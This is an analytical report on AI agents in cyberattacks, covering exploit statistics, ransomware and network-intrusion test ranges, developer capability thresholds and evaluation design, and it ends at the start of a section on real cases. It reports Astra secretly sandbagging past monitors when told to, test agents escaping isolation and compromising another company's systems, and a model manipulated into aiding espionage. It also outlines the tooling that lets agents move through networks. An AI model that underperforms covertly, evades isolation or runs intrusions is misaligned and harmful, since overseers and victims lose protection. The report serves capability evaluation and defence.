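Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. It also reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed from January through August. That was 141 flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

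The doubling of disclosures is mostly a change in what people find and report. Many of these people are defenders, so more disclosures can be good news if owners install the fixes. The number of exploited flaws is closer to a measure of harm. It rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to about 18 a month in 2026, an increase of roughly 70%.

GTIG attributes most of this growth to n-days, and its averages support that. The number of n-days exploited each month rose from about 2.5 in 2025 (10.5 flaws, about 8 of them zero-days) to about 7 in 2026 (18 flaws, about 11 of them zero-days). N-days therefore account for about 4.5 of the extra 7.5 flaws a month, or 60%. The increase is consistent with attackers using AI to study patches, but GTIG called that explanation only possible, and other causes, such as a few busy criminal groups, could produce the same numbers.

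In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam gave two possible explanations for why zero-days had risen so little. Either models aren't yet good enough to find many important ones, or attackers are finding them with AI and keeping them secret. He thought the second less likely, because so many researchers are using AI to look for the same flaws.

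The rise in zero-days is also hard to interpret because it depends so much on one month. An average of 11 a month over eight months is about 88, and 22 of those came in August. Without August, the average would have been about nine, barely above the 2025 average. However, TechInformed reports that GTIG counted 90 zero-days in 2025 and that the yearly total had stayed between 60 and 100 for five years. With about 88 by the end of August, 2026 will probably end well above that range.

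Public records understate AI's share of discovered software flaws. The CVE catalogue has no standard label for flaws that AI discovered, and large cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE number. AI's role in attacks is also hard to measure, because attackers don't report which tools they used.

The count of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the size of an attack, so AI could make attacks much larger without changing these figures. PaperCut adds at most two flaws to the total, however many organisations the attackers got into. Both flaws would count as zero-days even though the AI-assisted campaign came after the patch, because Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was available.

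AI can find flaws that criminals want, but the criminals who exploit them may not have used AI. An AI research agent called Hacktron discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within seven, but they could have written their exploits by hand. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) treats the exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

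GTIG also found that half of the flaws it attributed to AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Researchers tend to point their agents at important infrastructure and sensitive parts of programs, where serious flaws are more likely, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that AI is better than people at finding dangerous flaws.

### Exploits that don't work

AI has also made it easy to publish exploits that don't work. Hundreds of them appeared online after the October patches for two PHP flaws, and the Hindustan Times reports that AI most likely helped write them. Language models sometimes generate false details, and GTIG has seen attackers' models generate targets that don't exist.

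These failures are a reason to distrust any count of untested AI-written exploits. They also took up defenders' time, because security teams had to test the PHP exploits one by one in case any worked. An attacker with a practice server has a much easier job, because an agent can try exploits there until one works, as the PaperCut attacker's agents did in a single afternoon.

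## Can a model carry an attack through a whole network in tests?

The PaperCut attacks showed that agents can sometimes move through real networks after a break-in, but not how often they succeed. Researchers can measure that by setting up their own computers and networks, giving a model a goal, and letting it try several times.

### Ransomware 3.0

New York University's Ransomware 3.0 prototype starts on a single machine that the attacker has already infected. Raz and colleagues put a small program on that machine. The program contained instructions in plain English instead of the ready-made malicious code found in ordinary malware. It sent each instruction to a language model on another computer, received code in return and ran it. If the code failed, the model got a description of the problem and tried again.

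The researchers divided the attack into four phases: reconnaissance (describing the machine and listing its files), leverage (finding and reading the sensitive ones), launch (choosing what to do with them and doing it) and notification (writing the ransom note).

The researchers used two open-weight OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B. They did ten runs in each of three environments: a Windows personal computer, a company's Linux server, and a small computer standing in for an industrial controller. Each machine held 200 to 500 files, ten of them sensitive. The table shows the success rates, with the larger model first in each cell.

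| Task | Personal computer | Company server | Industrial controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the machine | 100% / 100% | 100% / 90% | 100% / 90% |
| List its files | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Pick out sensitive files | 100% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 100% / 70% |
| Read those files | 20% / 90% | 10% / 100% | 40% / 90% |
| Choose what to do with them | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
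| Carry out the choice | Copy: 70% / 50% | Encrypt: 90% / 80% | Destroy: 100% / 90% |
| Write a ransom note | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The larger model did badly at reading files because its safety training often led it to refuse. In one run on the company server, it refused to write code that would read personal data but then encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files anyway, so the refusal only made the ransom note less personal.

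The smaller model's encryption code ran in eight of its ten attempts but followed the specified method correctly in only one. An attacker could correct for most of the mistakes when unlocking the files, but in rare cases even the attacker might be unable to recover them.

The scores for picking out sensitive files are also doubtful. Raz and colleagues write that a run succeeded only if the model found all ten, which the larger model supposedly did every time on the industrial controller. Yet by another measure in the same paper, it found only 48% of the sensitive files there, against 83% on the personal computer and 78% on the server. The lower figures are probably the better guide. The researchers think the models had less knowledge of industrial files, whose importance comes from keeping a machine running and isn't obvious from their names.

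A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write and that AI companies charge for. Raz and colleagues put the cost at $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices, and at close to nothing for someone who runs a small open-weight model. These figures cover only the work on the infected machine.

### How a prototype became "PromptLock"

In August 2025, the security company ESET mistook the prototype for criminal malware. Its researchers found a sample that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal, a website for analysing suspicious files, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*. ESET (2025) named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. CyberScoop reports that ESET knew nothing about its origin except that the uploader was in the United States.

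ESET learned two days later that the code came from a university, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The company had been fairly careful, since its August 27 press release already called PromptLock a proof of concept. On September 3 it added a note about the academic study but still described the samples as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That description of the code is defensible, but PromptLock shouldn't be counted as an attack because it had no known victims.

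### Why models got lost in networks

Ransomware 3.0 never had to leave its first machine. Moving between machines was much harder for the models of the time. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic, tested several existing AI attack systems on ten simulated networks, using leading models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best system, in which the model typed commands directly after reading instructions written with an expert's help, stole some data in two of the ten networks. The other systems stole none.

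The logs showed several reasons for the failures. Depending on the model and the network, 47–90% of the best system's actions were irrelevant, such as guessing passwords or attacking services that had no usable flaw. When the model chose a useful action, it often got the command wrong. One failed exploit could then keep the model from discovering anything beyond that machine.

The few successful break-ins were fragile. The model often controlled a machine by repeating the exploit that had let it in, whereas human attackers would install software to keep a reliable connection. This method became more likely to fail with each additional machine. The model also had to keep the output of every earlier command in its working memory. In one run, 108 commands produced nearly 158,000 characters of text, more than 30,000 of them from a single list of files. Singer and colleagues think this clutter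 made it hard for the model to stick to a plan.

Their solution, a system called Incalmo, separates planning from execution. The language model gives high-level orders, such as scanning a network, moving to another machine or copying data out, and ordinary programs translate them into exact commands. Other programs maintain the connections to infected machines, work out possible routes and record what the attack has discovered, so the model can look up facts when it needs them.

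The researchers then compared Incalmo with the best earlier system on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, using Claude Sonnet 4 for both. They counted a network as a success if the system captured at least one important file or machine in at least one of five attempts. By this generous standard, Incalmo succeeded in 37 networks and the earlier system in three. Incalmo captured at least one important target on all five attempts in 28 networks, but it captured every important target in only nine. The successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

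The three networks where Incalmo failed required scans from both outside and inside. The model didn't seem to account for the possibility that a second scan, from a machine it had already taken over, could reveal something new.

One of the simulated networks in an earlier version of the study was based on the Colonial Pipeline attack. Anthropic reported that five of the six models the researchers tested with Incalmo achieved at least partial success on it.

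### Better tools or better models?

To see which parts of Incalmo mattered, Singer and colleagues also removed some of them and tested ten models on ten of the networks. When the models had to choose from 19 more basic actions instead of the high-level orders, none of them succeeded on any network. Without access to the records and the route-finding program, they succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

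Changing the model made less difference. With the full system, each of the ten models succeeded in six to nine of the ten networks. Small, cheap models with Incalmo did better than large ones without it. In a simulation of the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax, Claude Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo stole all the data from every database, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 without it stole only one file.

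In another experiment, the researchers replaced Incalmo's ordinary programs with agents built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, and tested the result on three networks. The attack still succeeded on all three when they replaced only the program for lateral movement, but it failed on all three when they replaced all five programs. This is consistent with small chances of failure at each step adding up over a long attack.

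These results suggest that a criminal with good tools could have carried out such an attack with a mediocre model even in 2025. But Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need to add others to threaten real networks. Incalmo also relied on a library of exploits for known flaws. Some of its success therefore reflects people's preparation.

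Newer models need less of this help. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an Anthropic update reporting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a minority of the networks with only standard, open-source tools. Anthropic found that on one of these networks, Sonnet 4.5 recognised a vulnerable program and recalled its flaw, while Sonnet 3.5 stalled at an earlier stage and stopped. Incalmo seems to have supplied skills that later models already have. The agents in the PaperCut attacks went further and wrote many of their own tools.

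### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a harder test called The Last Ones. It is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks, and has about 20 machines divided among four sections of a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

The model starts with access to the network but no passwords. It has to find vulnerable machines, steal credentials, spread from one section to the next and finally take data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model runs in a simple agent with a standard set of security tools, so it does both the planning and the detailed work that Incalmo gave to separate programs.

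Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven unfinished ones must have averaged about 18, more than halfway through the attack. A ransomware crew might not need to reach the final database if it already controlled enough machines to stop the company working.

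OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, finishing the range in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI later reported three in ten. By then, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, which focuses on operational technology.

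Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. A model that finishes three times in ten could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the difference between GPT-5.5's two results means little. Even the improvement from three to six could be partly luck. The change from never finishing to finishing several times is more informative, particularly since models from two companies achieved it. The Decoder reported that by the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the range, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

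If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a success rate of about 96% per step, after any retries, to finish 30% of runs, and about 98% to finish 60%. A small gain in per-step reliability can therefore double the number of completed attacks.

Some steps are harder than others, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI couldn't tell from the results whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it was bad at sustaining a long plan.

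### How long the model keeps trying

AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, more than 4,000 times as many as a run of Ransomware 3.0 uses. Models kept making progress as they used more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. AISI expects that it would have improved further with more tokens.

The effect also appears in AISI's shorter tests, which each cover one skill, such as taking a program apart to see how it works. AISI found that models solved about 8% of these tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some required up to 50 million. A test that stopped before 10 million tokens would have counted all of these as failures. It could therefore underestimate a model's danger, because a criminal can let the model run for longer.

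The cost of running a model is unlikely to deter attackers. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token attempt would cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. None of these models is known to have finished the range, so these figures aren't the cost of a successful attack. They are still far below the roughly $12,000 that an affiliate could expect from a $50,000 ransom demand under the assumptions above.

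### How fast models are improving

AISI tracks progress with a measure called a time horizon. It estimates how long each of its shorter tasks would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. This is the time a human expert would need, and the model may take much more or less.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the time horizon would grow nearly threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

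AISI declined to announce a third, faster trend. It said the two models' results might be an isolated jump, and its tests can no longer measure these models well. The longest task would take a person 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview succeeded on all six every time, and GPT-5.5 on five of them. When a model almost never fails, the tests can't measure how much harder a task would have to be for it to fail.

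The estimates have other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones, which understates the strongest models' abilities. However, leaving out any single model moved the 4.7-month doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from software engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit.

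A time horizon is also a poor guide to how a model would do in a long attack. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always completed separate tasks that would take an expert a working day, but they often failed to finish a 20-hour attack on The Last Ones. The range requires models to choose the order of the work themselves and to remember what they found many steps earlier.

### What the tests leave out

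None of the three tests covers a whole ransomware campaign.

| | Ransomware 3.0 | Incalmo | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An infected machine | Outside the network | Inside the network, without passwords |
| Spreading to other machines | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to the victim | Theft, encryption or destruction | Theft, or control of important machines | Theft |
| Active defenders | No | No | No |
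| Alarms with consequences | No | No | No |
| People using the systems | No | No | No |
| Extortion | A ransom note only | No | No |
| Payment | No | No | No |

Neither of the two network tests included encryption, but that probably makes little difference, since Ransomware 3.0 shows that even a modest model can write an encryption script, though not always correctly. Negotiation and payment also matter less, because a human can handle them.

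The effect of leaving users out of the test networks is harder to judge. Employees may notice a locked file or a strange login and report it. But they also reuse passwords and open dangerous attachments, which could give an agent routes that the test networks lack.

The biggest gap in these tests is that nobody defends the network. A model on The Last Ones loses nothing by setting off an alarm, so it can keep trying until its tokens run out. On a monitored network, the same behaviour could get it disconnected after a few attempts. Raz and colleagues recorded their prototype's effects on a server and saw little of the heavy disk activity that often reveals ransomware. But the model had encrypted only nine files, and the test had no security product in place to stop it.

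AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. Many possible victims have networks like these, including some small clinics and water utilities. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks. It is now building test ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

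## How should test results be turned into a judgement of capability?

Before a developer can use a model's score on a cyber range to judge whether the model is too dangerous to release, the developer has to decide how much ability is too much and whether the test measured that ability fairly. Companies usually make the first decision in advance by setting a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards.

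### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two cybersecurity thresholds. A model reaches one of them, High, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent security) or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

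A model can reach Critical in two ways. It can find zero-days of every severity and write working exploits for them, without human help, in "many hardened" critical systems, meaning important systems with strong defences. Or it can plan a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. In 2025 it committed to halting work on any Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough. It defined both levels in terms of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far more than one ransomware attack on a clinic would cause.

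GPT-6 Astra was the first model that might have reached the upper level. OpenAI wrote on August 7, 2026, that it couldn't rule out Critical ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and it confirmed the rating on September 1 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Between those dates, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer suited its newest systems (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

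The most direct evidence came from two tests on real, widely used software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had broken out of a browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections and asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

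These results show that Astra can write zero-day exploits with very little guidance. They are weaker evidence that it can do so for "many" critical systems, since they cover one browser and one operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, covers more targets. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in databases, browsers and phones. But it solved none of the hardest group of challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results may differ because OpenAI and Irregular mean different things by "hardened", or because OpenAI's long runs with many helpers brought out more of the model's ability.

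OpenAI gave numerical pass marks for several of Astra's biology tests but none for its cyber tests. The Critical rating was therefore a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, and outsiders can't recalculate it.

### Would a ransomware agent cross the line?

Anthropic has no comparable cyber threshold. According to a security commentator's analysis, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), offensive cyber isn't one of the four threat models in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and gets no formal rating. The commentator found this odd because cyber drove more of the changes in Anthropic's risk report than any other subject. Anthropic limits the danger by restricting who can use its models for which cyber tasks.

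Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A score on a cyber range isn't enough to determine whether a model has reached this threshold, because someone also has to estimate how many more attacks would happen and how bad they would be.

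| Threshold | Would a model that ran a full ransomware campaign cross it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Probably, if it beat reasonable defences or exploited useful flaws automatically |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not necessarily, since a campaign can rely on known flaws, stolen passwords and weak networks |
| Anthropic | There is no cyber threshold to cross |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Only if it added enough harm across all attacks |

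Which models count as High under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is open to dispute. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI described the level as covering models that can write remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A noisy agent that could only get into neglected networks would not fit that description, yet it could still shut down clinics. It would probably count under the framework's own wording, because it would remove the shortage of skilled intruders that limits ransomware now.

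OpenAI's category of long-range autonomy more closely matches the kind of attack that small utilities have most reason to fear. It covers the ability to carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, including deceiving people where necessary. But it is a research category with no High or Critical level of its own, so a company could apply its cyber thresholds correctly and never test for this kind of attack.

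### The choices that move a score

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic changed only the safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten multi-stage attack scenarios. With the safeguards that ordinary users get, all 50 attempts were blocked at the first prompt. With the access that Anthropic gives to verified defenders, four attempts succeeded, and with the access for authorised attack testers, 34 did (68%). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports almost the same success rate, 67.6%, for the model without any safeguards.

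A capability threshold should be based on the 68%, which measures what the model can do. The zero measures only what an ordinary customer can get by asking, and criminals may instead trick a model into helping, pose as a security firm or steal the model itself. The scenarios probably didn't include locking a victim's files, since Anthropic still blocks ransomware deployment for attack testers and none of their 50 attempts triggered a block.

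Five other choices can change a score as much as refusals do.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools | With Incalmo's high-level orders, each model succeeded on six to nine of ten networks; with more basic actions, none succeeded on any |
| Token budget | Models solved about 8% of AISI's shorter tasks only after at least 10 million tokens |
| Number of attempts | Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts at Irregular's scenarios, but at least once on nine of the ten |
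| Hints | GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 flaws with descriptions and one without |
| Defenders | The Last Ones has none, so an agent can set off alarms without consequences |

A weak test set-up understates a model's ability because a failure may come from the tools or the token budget rather than the model. Testers should therefore give the model the best tools and the largest token budget that a determined attacker could plausibly afford.

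Progress on undefended ranges may be weak evidence of a model's ability to attack monitored networks, at least for now. In Irregular's shorter tasks, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At evasion, or avoiding detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. If an attack had to get past five independent checks at Astra's rate, it would go unnoticed only about 4% of the time.

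### What ten attempts can show

Claude Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones was three successes in ten attempts. The 7% to 65% given above is an exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with that result. A model with a true rate of 7% would have about a one-in-forty chance of three or more successes, and a model with a true rate of 65% would have about the same chance of three or fewer.

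The newer version succeeded in six of ten runs, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88% for its true success rate. The two versions' intervals overlap between 26% and 65%, so both could have the same ability. If they did, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. An evaluator would need roughly 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time.

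Failures need even more careful interpretation, because a few failed attempts can't rule out a success rate high enough to sustain a ransomware business. Murray and colleagues estimated that a human crew can stay in business with a technical success rate of 6.4%, and a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 31%. To be 95% confident that a model's rate is below 6.4%, an evaluator would need to see 46 consecutive failures.

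Repeating the same tasks, or adding closely related ones, gives limited evidence of how a model would do on different tasks. Running Irregular's ten scenarios a thousand times would show very precisely how a model does on those ten, but much less about how it would do on an eleventh. SRE-Bench, one of the benchmarks OpenAI used for Astra, tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Its 262 files come from only 19 programs, so a model that understands one file may do well on a dozen others from the same program.

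Evaluators have to choose between the average success rate and the chance of at least one success. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. At 30% per attempt, five attempts give an 83% chance. The chance of at least one success is the better measure when an attacker can keep trying against one unmonitored victim, while the average rate is better when the first failure gets the intruder thrown off the network.

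### Leaked answers and models that recognise a test

Cyber benchmarks quickly become too easy for new models. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. By November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76%. OpenAI has since retired its capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench because its models had become too good for them.

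One of their replacements, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100%, partly from memory. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw described to it, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to take control. OpenAI built a new version with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

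Memorization may not explain the whole difference. The original test gives full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts takes control, and the new score may follow a stricter rule. The newer flaws may also be harder. A memorized exploit works just as well for a criminal attacking an unpatched server, so leaked answers mainly spoil a test as a measure of how the model would handle flaws that nobody has written about.

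A model may also underperform on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI requires either a test method that overcomes sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform secretly, Astra did so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted, but it makes a low score from a strong model less reassuring. Evaluators can check for sandbagging by looking for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy tasks but passing harder ones, and by training the model further on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps.

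A model can also look better behaved than it is if it recognises that it is being tested. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI still worries about this with GPT-6 Cyber, a later model that it also rated Critical, and tries to make its tests resemble real conditions. Realistic tests can be dangerous when the safeguards are off. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that agents in such a test got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems. A realistic test range therefore has to be cut off from the internet and use simulated websites and services instead.

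### Acting alone or helping a person

All of Astra's cyber results above come from autonomy tests, in which the model works alone. An uplift test measures the extra success, speed or scale that a person gains from using the model. To run one, researchers would give the same attack tasks to two randomly chosen groups, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. The group without the model should still have a search engine and ordinary hacking tools, because a real attacker would have them.

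Autonomy tests and uplift studies can give different results for the same model. A model that gets stuck halfway through every network would fail an autonomy test, but it could save days of work for an expert who took over where it got stuck. An agent that completes simple attacks alone might add little for that expert but make a beginner capable of carrying them out. An uplift study of ransomware should therefore test beginners and experienced intruders separately, and should count how many intrusions each person can run at once as well as how many succeed.

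OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the danger partly as lowering the barriers to entry for malicious people, which is a claim about uplift. But the cyber section of OpenAI's system card for Astra includes no controlled comparison of people with and without the model. The experts who led its tests were not allowed to contribute ideas. This was the right design for measuring autonomy, but it leaves open how much more Astra could do when working with a skilled person. Controlled comparisons are expensive, need volunteers with rare skills, and go out of date when the next model appears.

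*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, offers a way to relate test scores to real attacks. It breaks attacks into stages, identifies those that demand the most resources from attackers, and considers where AI would reduce that demand. For ransomware, a perfect score at writing encryption code would mean little because criminals can already lease such code cheaply. Moving through an unfamiliar network takes up most of a skilled intruder's time, so even a moderate score at that task would matter more.

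### A sound test of ransomware ability

A better test would start outside a simulated company's network and continue through theft, encryption and a ransom demand. Evaluators would score each phase as well as the whole chain. If the agent couldn't get in, they would give it a stolen password, which a criminal could buy, and record what it did next as a separate result. Encryption would count only if the victim couldn't undo it and the agent had kept a working key. A person playing the victim could negotiate without paying real money.

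Evaluators would need several different networks, each in two versions. One version would have no defenders, and the other would have ordinary security software and staff who could disconnect machines and change passwords. Comparing the AI's success rates on the two versions would show how much those defences helped. Some networks should resemble that of a small clinic with nobody monitoring it at night, since that is also a realistic target.

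At least one network should have an operational technology (OT) segment, with controllers running a simulated pump or production line. OpenAI lists disruption of OT among its catastrophic scenarios. The evaluators should record whether the agent reached the controllers and, separately, whether losing the office systems alone forced the operators to stop. Counting only compromised controllers would miss the kind of harm seen at Colonial Pipeline, which shut down its pipeline after ransomware hit its office systems.

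Professional penetration testers should attack the same networks as the AI, without using AI themselves. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a 30% success rate reflects the AI's skill or easy networks. OpenAI used a similar human baseline in biology, where it set the pass mark for one test from the scores of 12 experts.

The results should include the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. AISI estimated that a long run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85. At that price, a model that succeeded 30% of the time would cost about $280 per success, and one that succeeded 3% of the time would cost about $2,800, still well below the $12,000 expected income from a $50,000 demand. These costs exclude servers, stolen passwords and the criminal's time.

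The evaluators should fix the pass rule before the first run, so that nobody can adjust it to suit a release date. They could, for example, treat a model as capable unless they were 95% confident that its success rate was below the human crew's 6.4%. On any one network, 50 failures in 50 runs would give them that confidence, but a single success would not. At $85 each, 50 runs would cost about $4,250 in model fees, though human defenders would cost far more.

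This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI took a similar approach in August, when it acted because it couldn't rule out Critical ability. The strongest models would probably fail the rule on undefended networks, judging by their results on The Last Ones. Evaluators should therefore apply it separately to defended networks, where a failure would call for stronger safeguards.

### How much to publish

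Details that let outsiders check a test can also help attackers. OpenAI did not disclose the names or exact configurations of the products Astra broke into, or how the exploits worked, because some systems might still be unpatched. Irregular described the flaws it found only in general terms. Publishing the tasks would also put the answers into the training data of future models.

Evaluators should publish the number of runs, successes in each phase, token budget, hints, human help and the defenders' role, because readers can't interpret a score without these details and they give an attacker very little. Evaluators should withhold the prompts, the agent's software, working exploits and full records of successful attacks. A government institute or another outside team can inspect that material privately and repeat some of the runs. Irregular's separate evaluation of Astra was useful because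 it found a limit to Astra's capability against hardened targets that OpenAI's own two expert-led tests had not found.

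## What have attackers done with AI agents so far?

Criminals and spies have used AI agents in real attacks since at least 2025. The evidence from these attacks is weaker than that from tests, because investigators usually see only part of what happened and must infer whether a person or a model issued the commands. Many public accounts also have only one source, a company that may sell security products or the model used in the attack.

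The table places the main cases on the four-level scale. None of them reached Level 4.

| Case | The AI's part | The human's part | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | Explored networks, stole passwords and broke in | Directed the operation | Between 2 and 3 |
| GTG-1002, an espionage campaign, 2025 | Did 80–90% of the intrusion work | Picked the targets and manipulated the model into helping | 3 |
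| JadePuffer, June 2026 | Broke in, encrypted and deleted data, wrote a ransom note | Chose the victim and supplied servers and probably a password | 3 |
| 3AM, September 2026 | Probably wrote and corrected many of the commands | Chose each new task | 2 |
| ARTEX, from August 2026 | Scanned for weaknesses, exploited them and stole data | Gave the instructions | Up to 3 |

### Extortion with Claude Code

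In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software, to steal organisations' data and extort them. Claude Code automated the reconnaissance, password theft and break-ins. The criminal targeted health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and stole their data without encrypting it. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, according to The Japan Times (2025).

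Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations in one month. It described them as targeted in its summary and as "potentially" affected in its full report, so the figure is not a count of confirmed thefts. Some attacks clearly worked, since the criminal obtained health care data and financial information.

Even as a count of attempts, 17 a month is a lot for one person, since Murray and colleagues assumed about that rate for a whole ransomware crew. The comparison is rough, because stealing data takes less work than stealing it and encrypting a network. But Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, similarly told The Verge in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that one person with AI agents could now carry out an operation that might once have needed a team.

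Klein also said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". If he meant that Claude worked through each network without step-by-step direction, the case belongs at Level 3. It would be at Level 2 if the criminal gave Claude Code one request at a time and read each result before typing the next, as people often do.

### GTG-1002

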